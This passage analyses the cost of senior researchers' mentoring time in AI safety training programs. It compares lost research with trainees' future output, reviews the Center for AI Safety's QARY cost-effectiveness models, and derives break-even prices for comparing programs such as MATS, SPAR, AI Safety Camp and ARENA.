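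The average is too low if mentoring interrupts the researcher's main project, or if only half of her paid hours are research. In the second case, the 2018 median of $3 million represents 3,000 research hours over three years rather than 6,000, which doubles the price from $500 to $1,000 an hour. An estimate should make this correction only if it also counts displaced research in hours of concentrated work. Otherwise it would charge the higher price for hours that included email and meetings.

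Whether to use the mean or the median depends on why the answers differ. Rethink Priorities prefers the mean because a few hires may be worth far more than the rest, and an average that leaves them out would understate the total. The mean is right if the answers are accurate and the hires differ in value. If respondents were guessing wildly about hires of similar value, the median is safer, because one very high guess hardly affects it. The median is the better starting point here because there is so much evidence that the answers were hurried and confused.

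A better question could fix several of these problems. 80,000 Hours drafted one in which a genie offers either a new applicant or a sum of money that the respondent can distribute among any organisations or people. A training program could ask its mentors something similar: "Would you prefer 20 more hours for your own research next quarter, or $5,000 for the safety projects you think need it most?" Repeating the question with different sums would show the point at which each mentor switches from the hours to the money. Repeating it with 100 hours would show whether the amount of time affects her answer. If she wants the same sum for 100 hours as for 20, her answers can't support an hourly price.

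A program could also make some of the choices real, for instance by offering each mentor either a research manager expected to save her 10 hours or a donation to a safety project she names. Mentors would still have to guess how much time a manager would save them, and managers provide other benefits too. But mentors would have a reason to think carefully, and the money would go where they thought it would do the most good.

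### A range for current estimates

For a mentor with a salary price of $150, a defensible range is $150 to $700 for each hour of displaced research, with $350 as a working figure. Donors already pay the low end for such work. The high end is close to both the $690 from MATS mentors and the $650 from the 2018 median with salary added back. Those two figures come from answers to different hypothetical questions, and both probably overstate the value. Halving them gives $345 and $325, which are close to the top of the $195 to $340 range estimated from the stipends. Halving is a rough judgment, based on how much of the mentors' grants may have paid for other benefits and how much less extra money may have been worth to employers.

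The range excludes the 2018 mean of about $1,200 because a few very large answers, mostly from people outside AI safety research, pulled that mean up. The figure could still be right for an exceptional researcher. A program that values a mentor's time at $1,200 an hour should explain why and list that mentor's cost separately.

The mentor who spent 288 hours on four trainees lost 120 hours of research, net of their help:

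| Price of a lost research hour | Total cost | Cost per trainee | Spread over all mentor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $18,000 | $4,500 | $63 |
| $350 | $42,000 | $10,500 | $146 |
| $700 | $84,000 | $21,000 | $292 |

At $350 an hour, the total is almost the same as the $43,200 from charging all 288 hours at salary, but this is a coincidence of the example. If her trainees had returned nothing she could use, she would have lost 192 hours, and the cost at $350 would be $67,200, while the salary charge would still be $43,200.

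The low end of the range should be $300 for a mentor at METR's midpoint salary, since donors already pay that much for her work. For a laboratory researcher, it should be what a nonprofit pays for the same research. If the employer could replace some of the lost hours, the range should replace the $400 in the blended price. With *k* at 0.25 and a salary price of $150, the working figure of $350 gives a blended price of $300.

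A published estimate should show the results at all three prices and list the displaced hours separately, so that readers can substitute their own price. It should also give the year of each valuation, and say whether it includes salary and whether it is per lost research hour or per mentor hour. In this example, $350 per lost research hour and $146 per mentor hour describe the same $42,000 cost, but a reader who applied the $350 to all 288 mentor hours would get $100,800.

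## Comparing research lost now with research gained later

A range of $150 to $700 an hour leaves a lot of room for error. A funder who mainly wants more AI safety research can avoid pricing mentor time. Mentoring reduces the field's research this year, and trainees produce research in later years, so the funder can measure both in research time and compare them.

The unit here is the *senior research-year*, one year of full-time work (2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours) by a researcher of the mentor's ability.

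### A ledger for one trainee

If all 36 contact hours from the earlier tally displace research and the trainee gives no help in return, the loss is 0.018 senior research-years. The 36 hours are close to the 30 that each trainee displaced in the earlier example with a net loss.

The other side of the ledger is the research the trainee will do because of the program:

**research gained = chance of a counterfactual researcher × value relative to the mentor × discounted years of work**

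Every input below is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Research the mentor loses | 36 hours |
| Chance that the trainee becomes a counterfactual researcher | 25% |
| Value of the trainee's research, relative to the mentor's | 20% |
| Years of research | 5, starting next year |
| Value lost for each year of delay | 20% |

If fellows enter the field at the 75 percent rate that MATS reports, a 25 percent chance means that one in three of those who enter would not have done so without the program. The 20 percent relative value fits the surveys in which respondents valued a senior person at roughly four to seven times a junior one. The yearly discount comes from the Center for AI Safety's models, described below.

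Research done next year counts at 0.8 of its full value, and the following years count at 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. The five years add up to 2.689 discounted years:

**0.25 × 0.20 × 2.689 = 0.134 senior research-years**

The field gains about seven and a half times as much research as it loses, since the mentor gives up 36 hours and the trainee is expected to produce the equivalent of 269. The gain would still equal the loss if the trainee's chance of becoming a counterfactual researcher were only 3.3 percent, which is 0.018 ÷ (0.20 × 2.689).

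The break-even chance rises in proportion to the share of a year's research that the mentor loses. It would double to 6.7 percent if all 72 hours in the full tally displaced research, or if she lost 36 hours from a year with only 1,000 hours of concentrated research.

A shortage of jobs could reduce the gain much more. Suppose the trainee takes a post that would otherwise have gone to someone 80 percent as good, who now leaves the field. The field gains only the remaining 20 percent of her research, or 0.027 senior research-years, and the break-even chance rises to 16.7 percent. But the ledger omits the gain from trainees who would have joined the field anyway but start sooner. If half of all trainees start three months earlier because of the program, that alone adds 0.02 senior research-years per trainee, slightly more than the 0.018 the mentor loses.

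The gain is also less certain than the loss. If a mentor gives up 144 hours to train four people, and each has an independent 25 percent chance of becoming a counterfactual researcher, there is a 32 percent chance that none of them does. A mentor with one small group can't rely on the average the way a funder who supports hundreds of trainees can.

### Using the same scale for both sides

Readers can convert the ledger to dollars if they apply the same price to the mentor's research and the trainee's. At $350 for an hour of senior research, the mentor's 36 hours cost $12,600 and the trainee's expected research is worth about $94,000. At $700, both figures double. The ratio is the same at any price, so a high value for senior research is not enough reason by itself to conclude that mentoring is a poor use of time.

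A funder can easily break this rule when the two figures come from different surveys. Suppose she charges $700 for each lost hour and credits the program with $125,000 for each new researcher, the median value in the grantmaking survey. She is then treating everything the new researcher will ever do as equal to 179 hours, or about four and a half weeks, of the mentor's work. Under the ledger's assumptions, a person who is certain to become a counterfactual researcher produces the equivalent of 1,076 senior hours. The funder should either value that person at about $750,000 or lower her price for a senior hour to $116. She could also reject the ledger's assumptions, but she would need to say that she expects much less from new researchers.

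Inconsistent prices can also make a program look too good. Pricing the mentor's hours at her salary rate of $150 and the trainee's future research hours at $350 makes the gain look 17 times as large as the loss. If salary is the right price for the mentor's research because money could buy the same work elsewhere, it is also the right price for equivalent research by the trainee, whose 269 hours are then worth about $40,000.

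The comparison must also include the program's cash spending. After subtracting the mentor's loss, the expected gain is 233 senior hours per trainee, worth about $35,000 at $150 an hour and about $82,000 at $350. The stipend and advertised compute for a MATS fellow come to $43,200, excluding rent and staff. That is more than the research is worth at the lower hourly price, but less than it is worth at the higher one. A funder who places a very high value on senior research should therefore be more willing to pay for this program, as long as she also believes that trainees will produce more research than their mentors give up. A higher hourly price counts against a program only when mentors lose more research than trainees produce.

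### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned a set of models that is the fullest published attempt to measure training programs in research time. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) applies these models to four programs. Their unit is the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY), defined as 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

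A year of a professor's work counts as 10 scientist-years, and a year of an engineer's or PhD student's work counts as 0.1. The modellers then multiply by the person's ability and the topic's relevance. CAIS rates research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can later trigger) as 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and gives some other machine learning research a relevance of zero.

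The modellers add up a participant's research over the next 60 years:

**QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × researcher type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt**

They make the same calculation for a world without the program and take the difference as the program's benefit. That benefit includes any gain from moving people to more relevant topics, even if they would have become researchers anyway.

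In a simplified example, a $200,000 program supports 10 undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and could then work for 58 years. Without the program, they would do research irrelevant to safety. Ignoring discounting and changes in productivity, each student is expected to produce 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The program is therefore expected to produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

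The full models give these results:

| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 10 days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: one scientist on trojans for 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
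| Comparison: one PhD student on trojans for 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The student group is a composite of several real ones. Atlas also had aims outside technical safety research, which the models do not count. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic values where they were very unsure, and Atlas still came last.

The absolute estimates depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. The estimate for undergraduate stipends fell from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340 after the modellers adjusted for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount. The same adjustments reduced the estimate for Atlas about 70-fold but the estimate for the student group only about 20-fold, because some of the group's members were already PhD students and would start research sooner. The relevance of the research is even harder to settle,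 and the modellers think that two plausible views of which topics matter could change a program's estimated impact by a factor of 1,000.

### Whether supervisors' time enters the costs

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses average wages to convert part of each program's budget into hours of work by paid staff, then includes that labour in the program's cost. This prices organisers' time at close to salary. In one test, the modellers raised and lowered the fixed hours by a factor of about 1.8 and wages by a factor of about 1.3, and cost-effectiveness changed by less than a factor of about three for every program.

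The stipend program connected undergraduates with research opportunities in machine learning safety and paid them, so they presumably had supervisors. Its $50,000 budget consists of $1,900 in fixed costs and about $48,000 in costs that rise with the number of students, such as stipends and advertising. The published description includes no cost for supervisors' time, either in dollars or as lost research. CAIS's parameter documentation has a tab for the inputs of every program, and the code is public, so anyone who reuses the 340 figure should first check both for supervisors' hours.

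The post's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. At the stage where the modellers still credit each student with 1.16 QARYs, the stipend program produces 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. If each student takes 36 hours of a supervisor's research time and gives nothing back, the loss depends on who the supervisor is.

| Supervisor | QARYs per year of her work | Lost per student | Lost for 24 students | Left of the 17 gained |
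|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student | 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.04 | 17 |
| Average scientist | 1 | 0.018 | 0.4 | 16.6 |
| Professor | 10 | 0.18 | 4.3 | 12.7 |
| The scientist in the trojans comparison | 84 | 1.5 | 36 | −19 |

The first three rows assume average ability and research as relevant as adversarial robustness. With PhD students or average scientists as supervisors, omitting their time hardly matters. With professors, the program loses a quarter of its benefit and falls to about 250 QARYs per million dollars, still the highest of the four student programs. If the weight of 10 already credits professors for the students they supervise, the loss is less than 4.3.

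The last row changes the conclusion, because mentoring there loses more research than it gains. The modellers gave the scientist in their trojans comparison 10 times the average ability and a topic 10 times as relevant. With those values, 36 hours of her research is worth 1.5 QARYs, while the average stipend student produces 0.7 over a career. She would break even at about 17 hours per student. Supervisors of safety projects probably work on relevant topics, so a relevance well above 1 is realistic for many of them, but few are likely to have 10 times the average ability.

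MATS fellows should be worth more than these undergraduates because most are closer to a research job, but the example shows how the consistency rule works within the models. The modellers multiply students' future research by relevance and ability, so an estimate that adds supervisors' time must weight that time the same way. Entering the scientist's 36 hours at $150 an hour would add only $5,400 per student to the cost, and the program would still appear to produce 17 QARYs.

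### What readers questioned

Readers of the post mostly questioned the inputs. One asked what the weights for different kinds of researchers were based on, where the differences in ability came from, and which inputs reflected CAIS's own views rather than evidence such as participant surveys. The post partly answers these questions. Its defaults come from surveys of people who run such programs and from CAIS staff, and most are second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. The weight of 10 for professors is therefore a weak basis for pricing their time.

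Another reader doubted that funding a scientist for one year could produce 84 years of research. One of the modellers replied that the scientist's ability and topic each contribute a factor of 10, which makes 100, and that discounting within the year and slightly lower productivity reduce this to 84. The same factor of 100 shrinks for the PhD student because PhD students have a weight of 0.1 and are only about half as productive as they will be at their peak. The modeller also defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students, arguing that few graduates become scientists and that the gap in citations is probably even larger.

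The last objection came from a reader who found that every ability setting in the code's parameter files equals one, and asked where the tenfold ability came from. This doesn't show that there is an error, because the comparison programs may get their values from somewhere else. The question matters because the tenfold ability accounts for much of the loss in the last row of the table.

These objections weaken the QARY totals more than the framework. A program can replace every weight with its own and still use the method, provided it applies the same weights to mentors and trainees. The senior research-year is simpler for comparing a mentor with her own trainees, because it needs only one weight, the value of the trainee's research relative to the mentor's.

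### Why the loss counts for more when timelines are short

The mentor loses research during the program, and the field gets most of the trainee's research years later. The yearly discount therefore reduces the gain and hardly affects the loss.

The modellers chose 20 percent because new research topics often grow exponentially at first. A person who joins a field of 3 researchers can influence its direction far more than one who joins a field of 300. They suggest that if work on the inner mechanisms of AI models had begun a year earlier, that field might now have 20 percent more researchers. They also consider 30 percent plausible, and mention short timelines as a reason for a higher rate. (An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some advanced level, such as doing most research without people.)

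Discounting reduces the estimated value of programs for younger students most. If the trainee in the ledger first needed five more years of study, her expected research would fall from 0.134 to 0.044 senior research-years, and the break-even chance would rise to about 10 percent. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* ranks the student group, which includes PhD students, first among the student programs at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

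Short timelines can also shorten the period in which a trainee's research matters. Suppose it matters for only two years, perhaps because AI systems do the work after that, and the other assumptions stay the same:

**0.25 × 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 0.072 senior research-years**

The gain is still four times the loss, and the break-even chance is about 6.3 percent. But a shorter horizon leaves much less margin if other assumptions are also unfavorable. If the mentor loses 72 hours, the trainee has only a 10 percent chance of becoming a counterfactual researcher, and her work is worth 10 percent of the mentor's, then the field loses 0.036 senior research-years and gains about 0.014. None of those assumptions is extreme for a program that selects its trainees loosely.

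A cut-off at two years is artificial. Someone unsure about timelines could instead assume a 25 percent chance each year that junior research stops mattering. Each year is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 times as much as the year before, and five years of work yield 0.069, almost the same as with the two-year cut-off. In that case, the 20 percent discount should exclude any allowance for timelines, or the same belief will reduce the gain twice.

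Automation may also arrive gradually and affect juniors first. If AI systems take over the simpler parts of research, the value of the trainee's work could fall from 20 percent of the mentor's to 5 percent. Over five years she would then yield 0.034 senior research-years, less than twice the loss, and the break-even chance would be 13.4 percent. The loss could also grow, since a mentor who directs AI agents may do more research per hour. However, trainees can direct agents too, and many people become much better researchers with experience. If the trainee's relative value rose from 20 percent in the first year to 100 percent in the fifth, she would yield 0.345 senior research-years.

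The opposing view is that research becomes more valuable with time. The modellers acknowledge that the most useful safety work may need more advanced models and better concepts than researchers have today. They reply that future systems will probably use the same basic technology, so current work should largely carry over, and that tests and benchmarks can outlast changes in design. But they also expected research on deception and power-seeking to become more relevant once people built agents from language models. Such agents are now common, so a researcher in 2026 can directly study behaviour she would have had to partly imagine in 2023. That supports the opposing view for at least some topics.

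The table shows the expected gain per trainee at different discounts, with the break-even chance in brackets. The other assumptions are the same as in the first ledger.

| Research done a year later is worth | Five years of research | Two years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less | 0.097 (4.6%) | 0.060 (7.6%) |
| 20% less | 0.134 (3.3%) | 0.072 (6.3%) |
| The same | 0.250 (1.8%) | 0.100 (4.5%) |
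| 20% more | 0.446 (1.0%) | 0.132 (3.4%) |

If later research is worth more, mentors should spend more time now training people to do it. But the more advanced models that would make later research more valuable may also do much of it themselves. If research gains 20 percent in value each year but people do it for only two more years, the result is 0.132 senior research-years per trainee, almost the same as the 0.134 from the original assumptions.

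## Recomputing which programs look cheap

Comparing a mentor's lost research with her trainee's later research shows whether mentoring is worthwhile. A funder with a limited budget also has to choose between programs, so that comparison must include cash. The formula for full cost uses the cash spent per trainee, the mentor hours per trainee, and the chance that the trainee becomes a counterfactual researcher. None of the programs below publishes all three figures, so each comparison rests partly on assumptions.

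### What four types of program spend and produce

The most careful published estimate of a counterfactual rate is for AI Safety Camp, a part-time program that puts newcomers in teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, tracked 101 people from three past camps. Twenty-one of them had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9 percent, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Arb settled on a rate of 5 to 10 percent.

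The organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb Research assumed about 100 participants. That comes to $600 to $3,000 per participant and $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Neither range includes the cost of the mentors' time.

The rate is uncertain. In a separate survey, 24 of 249 participants replied, and four of them, including a co-founder of Arb Research, called the camp pivotal. That is 17 percent of respondents, but only 1.6 percent of all participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else. Applicants are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have found another way into the field.

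SPAR is a much larger part-time program, but published figures don't show what it spends on each new researcher. Kairos, which runs it, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programs. The resulting ratio of $625,000 per person is meaningless because the money pays for future work, including workshops and an incubator, while the 80 people came through earlier and much smaller programs.

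SPAR's mentor hours are easier to estimate. According to a Kairos job advertisement, each round has more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors, or about three mentees for each mentor. If a mentor spends 2 to 10 hours a week for 13 weeks, each mentee takes 8 to 42 hours of mentor time.

MATS represents the full-time residential type. In an appeal for MATS's 2026 funding, Ryan Kidd wrote that each additional fellow costs $40,800. This marginal cost presumably excludes staff and offices that MATS would pay for anyway, so the average cost is probably higher. MATS was supporting two groups of 100 fellows a year, and its $20.9 million in gifts for 2025 comes to about $104,500 per fellow, although some of that money may have been for later years.

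Costs also change between cohorts. In autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offers $5,000 a month as a stipend and $8,000 a month for compute, or about $30,000 over ten weeks. In the 12-week winter program, stipend and compute come to $43,200, which is more than Kidd's figure for an additional fellow. The comparison below assumes $60,000, which leaves $16,800 for housing, meals, travel and staff. Other residential programs may cost less. Pivotal (2025), a nine-week research fellowship in London, offered a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, with meals and support for travel, accommodation and compute.

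MATS publishes placement rates but no counterfactual rate, and one can't be calculated from its 2025 alumni survey, which MATS (2026) analysed by cohort. In all but one cohort, at least 90 percent of respondents said they worked at an AI safety organisation, but only 123 of roughly 450 alumni replied. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the answers as an upper bound on its impact. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone could have benefited in all these ways and still have found a research job without MATS. The comparison therefore uses the counterfactual rate of 25 percent assumed in the previous section's ledger.

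AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each, and gives them about $15,000 a month for compute. The stipend for its 2026 cohorts was $3,850 a week, or a little over $65,000 in total, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Stipend and compute come to about $125,000 per fellow, before staff and workspace. More than 35 percent of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety, and many others took safety jobs elsewhere. Some of them would surely have found such jobs without the fellowship, so the comparison again assumes 25 percent.

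A taught course needs far fewer mentor hours. ARENA, a five-week course in London on machine learning for AI safety, relies on written material, paired programming and teaching assistants. According to ARENA (2026), 26 people finished the course that ended in June. Senior researchers gave at least two talks a week, and one of the rotating teaching assistants, Callum McDougall, works at Google DeepMind. Suppose nine talks took four hours each, including preparation, a researcher with another job taught for 40 hours, and each participant had an hour of career advice from someone in the field. The total would be 102 hours, or about four per participant.

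ARENA's outcomes also show why placements are a poor substitute for a counterfactual rate. Six participants finished the course with confirmed full-time positions in AI safety or alignment, but all six had their offers before it began. Two others were in hiring processes that came directly from being at the course or its venue. If one of those two got a job and would not otherwise have joined the field, the rate would be about 4 percent. The comparison assumes 5 percent. It also assumes $15,000 in cash per participant, because ARENA's impact report gives no cost.

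| Type of program | Cash per trainee | Mentor hours per trainee | Counterfactual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time, volunteer mentors | $3,000 (top of AI Safety Camp's range) | 30 (assumed, within SPAR's range) | 5% (bottom of Arb Research's range) |
| Full-time residential | $60,000 (partly assumed) | 36 (MATS survey rate over 12 weeks) | 25% (assumed) |
| Laboratory fellowship | $125,000 (Anthropic's stipend and compute) | 51 (assumed, 3 a week for 17 weeks) | 25% (assumed) |
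| Taught course | $15,000 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 5% (assumed) |

The formula then gives these costs per counterfactual researcher:

| Type of program | Cash only | $100 per mentor hour | $350 | $690 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time, volunteer mentors | $60,000 | $120,000 | $270,000 | $474,000 |
| Full-time residential | $240,000 | $254,400 | $290,400 | $339,360 |
| Laboratory fellowship | $500,000 | $520,400 | $571,400 | $640,760 |
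| Taught course | $300,000 | $308,000 | $328,000 | $355,200 |

The part-time program goes from cheapest to third cheapest as the price of a mentor hour rises, because it uses 600 mentor hours for each researcher it adds. The taught course uses only 80, so its cost rises by less than a fifth. But the course's rank depends almost entirely on two assumptions about ARENA, and the formula leaves out one of its main benefits, the time it saves people who would have joined the field anyway. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, so the course may have saved these people more than a month.

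The laboratory fellowship looks expensive because the table includes every dollar the company spends. Donors to AI safety nonprofits pay none of it. For the field as a whole, the company's money counts as a cost only to the extent that it would otherwise have paid for useful safety work. If 20 percent of it would have, the cash cost falls to $25,000 per fellow. With mentors' time priced at $350 an hour, each counterfactual researcher would then cost $171,400, less than in any other program in the table. Mentors' time would make up more than 40 percent of that cost and be the part most worth checking, because Anthropic's fellows work with some of its most senior researchers.

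Grants for independent study need hardly any mentor time. Arb Research found that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on AI safety, paid an average of $53,000 a year for projects that involved learning research skills. If one in four recipients became a researcher because of a year's grant, each new researcher would cost $212,000. The part-time program would then be cheaper only if mentor time were priced below about $253 an hour. Arb Research instead generously assumed that every such grant produced a new researcher, which would make grants cheaper than the part-time program at any price for mentor time.

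### The break-even hour price

Call the part-time program Program A and the residential one Program B. A is 20 times cheaper per trainee, four times cheaper in cash per counterfactual researcher, and only 7 percent cheaper when mentor time costs $350 an hour. At some higher price the two must cost the same:

**break-even hour price = difference in cash cost per counterfactual researcher ÷ difference in mentor hours per counterfactual researcher**

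**($240,000 − $60,000) ÷ (600 − 144) = about $395**

A costs less than B only when mentor time is priced below $395 an hour. At $100 an hour, A costs $120,000 and B costs $254,400. At $690, the value MATS mentors put on an hour, A costs $474,000 and B costs $339,360. A funder who uses this method only has to decide whether a mentor hour is worth more or less than $395, so she doesn't need an exact price.

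The $395 break-even price is per mentor hour, while the research-value prices in the earlier sections were mostly per hour of lost research. If mentors in both programs lose 120 hours of research for every 288 mentor hours, as in the earlier example with a net loss, the break-even price is about $947 per lost research hour. The defensible range for current estimates stopped at $700, so Program A would be cheaper across the whole range. If every mentor hour displaces a full hour of research and the trainees give nothing back, the break-even price stays at $395, which is within the range, so either program could be cheaper.

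### Why the counterfactual rate can matter more than the price

The break-even price depends on the two counterfactual rates only through their ratio. If *k* is the number of times likelier a trainee in B is to become a counterfactual researcher, the formula becomes:

**break-even hour price = (B's cash per trainee − k × A's cash per trainee) ÷ (k × A's hours per trainee − B's hours per trainee)**

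With rates of 25 and 5 percent, *k* is 5, and the break-even price is ($60,000 − $15,000) ÷ (150 − 36), or $395 again. If *k* is 1.2 or less, A is cheaper at any price of mentor time, because it costs less cash than B and uses no more mentor hours for each researcher. If *k* is 20 or more, B is cheaper at any price.

Published estimates for AI Safety Camp alone span most of the range between these limits. If B stays at 25 percent and A is set to 1.6 percent, which comes from counting every non-respondent as a failure, the break-even is $30 an hour. It rises to about $857 with the 7.9 percent from tracking participants, and to over $6,000 with the 17 percent of survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. The break-even therefore varies by a factor of about 200 across estimates for one program, while the defensible prices for a lost research hour differ by a factor of less than five.

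The table changes one or two inputs at a time and shows both programs at $350 per mentor hour.

| Change | Break-even hour price | Program A at $350 | Program B at $350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $395 | $270,000 | $290,400 |
| A's counterfactual rate is 2.5% | $114 | $540,000 | $290,400 |
| A's counterfactual rate is 10% | $1,346 | $135,000 | $290,400 |
| B's counterfactual rate is 12.5% | $1,346 | $270,000 | $580,800 |
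| B's counterfactual rate is 50% | $114 | $270,000 | $145,200 |
| A takes 15 mentor hours per trainee | $1,154 | $165,000 | $290,400 |
| A takes 60 mentor hours per trainee | $170 | $480,000 | $290,400 |
| B costs $30,000 in cash per trainee | $132 | $270,000 | $170,400 |
| B includes the extension: $95,000 and 72 hours | $1,026 | $270,000 | $480,800 |

The last row includes MATS fellows' time after week 12. If about three-quarters of them stay for six months, as MATS reported for one cohort, the current extension stipend adds about $35,000 per fellow in the main program, before housing and compute. Mentor hours rise to 72, the earlier full tally, which also covers selection and references. Stipends and mentor hours have to cover the same period. Counting the extension's stipends but only the first 12 weeks of mentoring would understate how much B depends on its mentors, while counting the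 extension's mentoring without its stipends would make B look far too cheap.

The extension may also raise the counterfactual rate, because it gives fellows time to look for a safety job before they need to take any job for the income. If the rate for B rose from 25 to 45 percent, B's figure in the last row would fall to about $267,000, slightly less than A's. MATS could estimate this effect by comparing fellows who just missed a place in the extension with those who just got one.

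### Junior mentors and senior mentors

The calculation so far uses the same hourly price for mentors in both programs, but a part-time program such as SPAR also accepts junior mentors. SPAR didn't require its fall 2025 mentors to have mentored before, and on an older site it told junior researchers they could use the program to find out whether leading research suited them.

Suppose an hour of a mentor's time is worth $200 at A and $690 at B. A then costs $60,000 plus 600 hours at $200, or $180,000 per counterfactual researcher, while B still costs $339,360. Raising the rate from $100 to $690 for all mentors had made B cheaper, but a reasonable adjustment for seniority makes A cheaper again.

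If an hour of A's mentors' time is worth less than 24 percent of an hour of B's, A is cheaper at every price, because its 600 hours cost less than B's 144. Respondents to the surveys in the earlier section on research value rated a senior person as worth roughly four to seven times a junior one, so a junior hour is worth 14 to 25 percent of a senior hour. A program whose mentors are mostly at the level of a recent MATS fellow could therefore be cheap even if senior researchers' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. SPAR also has senior mentors, so it would have to report their hours separately.

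The lower hourly price for junior mentors is fair only if the counterfactual rate also comes from trainees those mentors taught, not from groups with famous mentors. Junior mentors may also produce weaker researchers, and the formula doesn't account for this because it counts every counterfactual researcher equally. At $339,360 against $180,000 for the other program, B would still be the better purchase if its researchers did at least 1.9 times as much useful work over their careers.

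Timing can make a similar difference. If A's trainees are students who start research three years later than B's, a discount of 20 percent a year reduces the value of their work by almost half, and A's advantage disappears. Kairos has some evidence that the delay is shorter now. It used to estimate that its most promising participants would take one to three years to start having an impact, and it now estimates five to nine months. The new estimate covers only about the top tenth of SPAR's mentees, and Kairos bases it on people it has seen start having an impact unusually fast, so the typical mentee probably takes longer.

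Comparing programs as rivals can also mislead when the same people attend several. Arb Research describes training programs at different career stages as complements. Suppose a student would never have become a researcher without both a part-time program and a residential one. Each program can truthfully count her as a counterfactual researcher, but funders paid for two places and the field gained one researcher. A funder adding up the results of all its grants should count her once. If it closes the part-time program because the residential one costs less per researcher, fewer good people may apply to the residential one.

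### How the hour price changes whom to admit

A high price on mentors' hours also affects which trainees a program should take. In the earlier example from 80,000 Hours, the hire who produces $150,000 a year is one of three. Each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time, but the other two would produce only $110,000 and $100,000. These figures are illustrative. The last two columns below subtract other values for the same management time.

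| Work produced | Added if management costs $100,000 | If it costs $50,000 | If it costs $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| $110,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | −$10,000 |
| $100,000 | nothing | $50,000 | −$20,000 |

The first person produces 36 percent more than the second but adds five times as much once the cost of managing each of them is subtracted. If management cost half as much, she would add less than twice as much as the second person. If it cost $120,000, only she would be worth hiring. Selection therefore matters most where mentors' time is most valuable. A program with very senior mentors should leave a place empty rather than fill it with a candidate who barely meets the standard, while a program with junior mentors can admit more people and see who does well.

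The management time each person needs matters as much as her output. If the third hire worked independently and took only $50,000 of the manager's time, she would add $50,000, the same as the first. 80,000 Hours notes that a trusted and independent hire might need almost no management, while a bad fit could need a great deal. An application process that tests only research ability will miss this, so a program could also ask referees how much supervision an applicant needed, or look at how she used feedback in a trial project.

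Careful selection also takes mentors' time, unless the program handles the first round without them. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had language models screen and score about 2,200 applications. About 600 applicants went on to apply to individual mentors, who made around 120 offers. At half an hour per application, as in the earlier tally, the screening saved mentors at least 800 hours of reading, or nearly seven hours per offer. If the models rejected some people a mentor would have chosen, weaker trainees offset part of that saving. MATS could estimate the loss by sending mentors a small random sample of the rejected applications.

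### Research managers as a substitute for mentor hours

Hiring research managers is the most direct way to replace mentor hours with cash. A job posting from MATS (2025) offered $48 to $82 an hour. Adding benefits and overhead at the rates used earlier for nonprofit researchers brings the cost to $80 to $137, with a midpoint of $109. A mentor hour costs $150 even at a low salary-based price, so a research manager who could replace a mentor hour for hour would save money.

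MATS's winter 2023–24 mentors gained 8.9 productive hours on average, which suggests that an hour of a research manager's time frees much less than an hour of a mentor's. MATS doesn't publish how long research managers spent on each mentor's group, but suppose a manager spends an hour and a half a week on each of three trainees, including the check-in and the report to the mentor. Those 45 hours over the ten-week program cost $4,905, or about $551 for each mentor hour freed. At the median gain of 4 hours, each mentor hour costs over $1,200. If saving mentors' time were the only benefit, most programs should not hire research managers.

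But trainees in the same cohort also gain an average of 21 productive hours each. Three trainees gain 63 hours, worth $2,520 at the current MATS stipend of $40 an hour. If a mentor hour is worth $350, the mentor's gain is worth another $3,115, and the two gains together exceed the cost by about $700. If a mentor hour is worth $150, the total is $3,855, which is less than the cost. Self-reported hours are weak evidence for a margin this narrow, and the figure for the manager's time is a guess.

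MATS also asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time on their trainees if there had been no research managers. Fifty-seven percent said "probably not", 36 percent "probably yes" and 7 percent "almost certainly yes" (matching 8, 5 and 1 out of 14 people). For the mentors who would not have spent the time, the manager mostly added support that trainees would otherwise have lacked. If the other 43 percent would have put in all 45 hours, research managers would have saved an average of 19 hours per mentor. Mentors reported saving only 8.9 hours, perhaps because they would have done the same work faster or done less of it.

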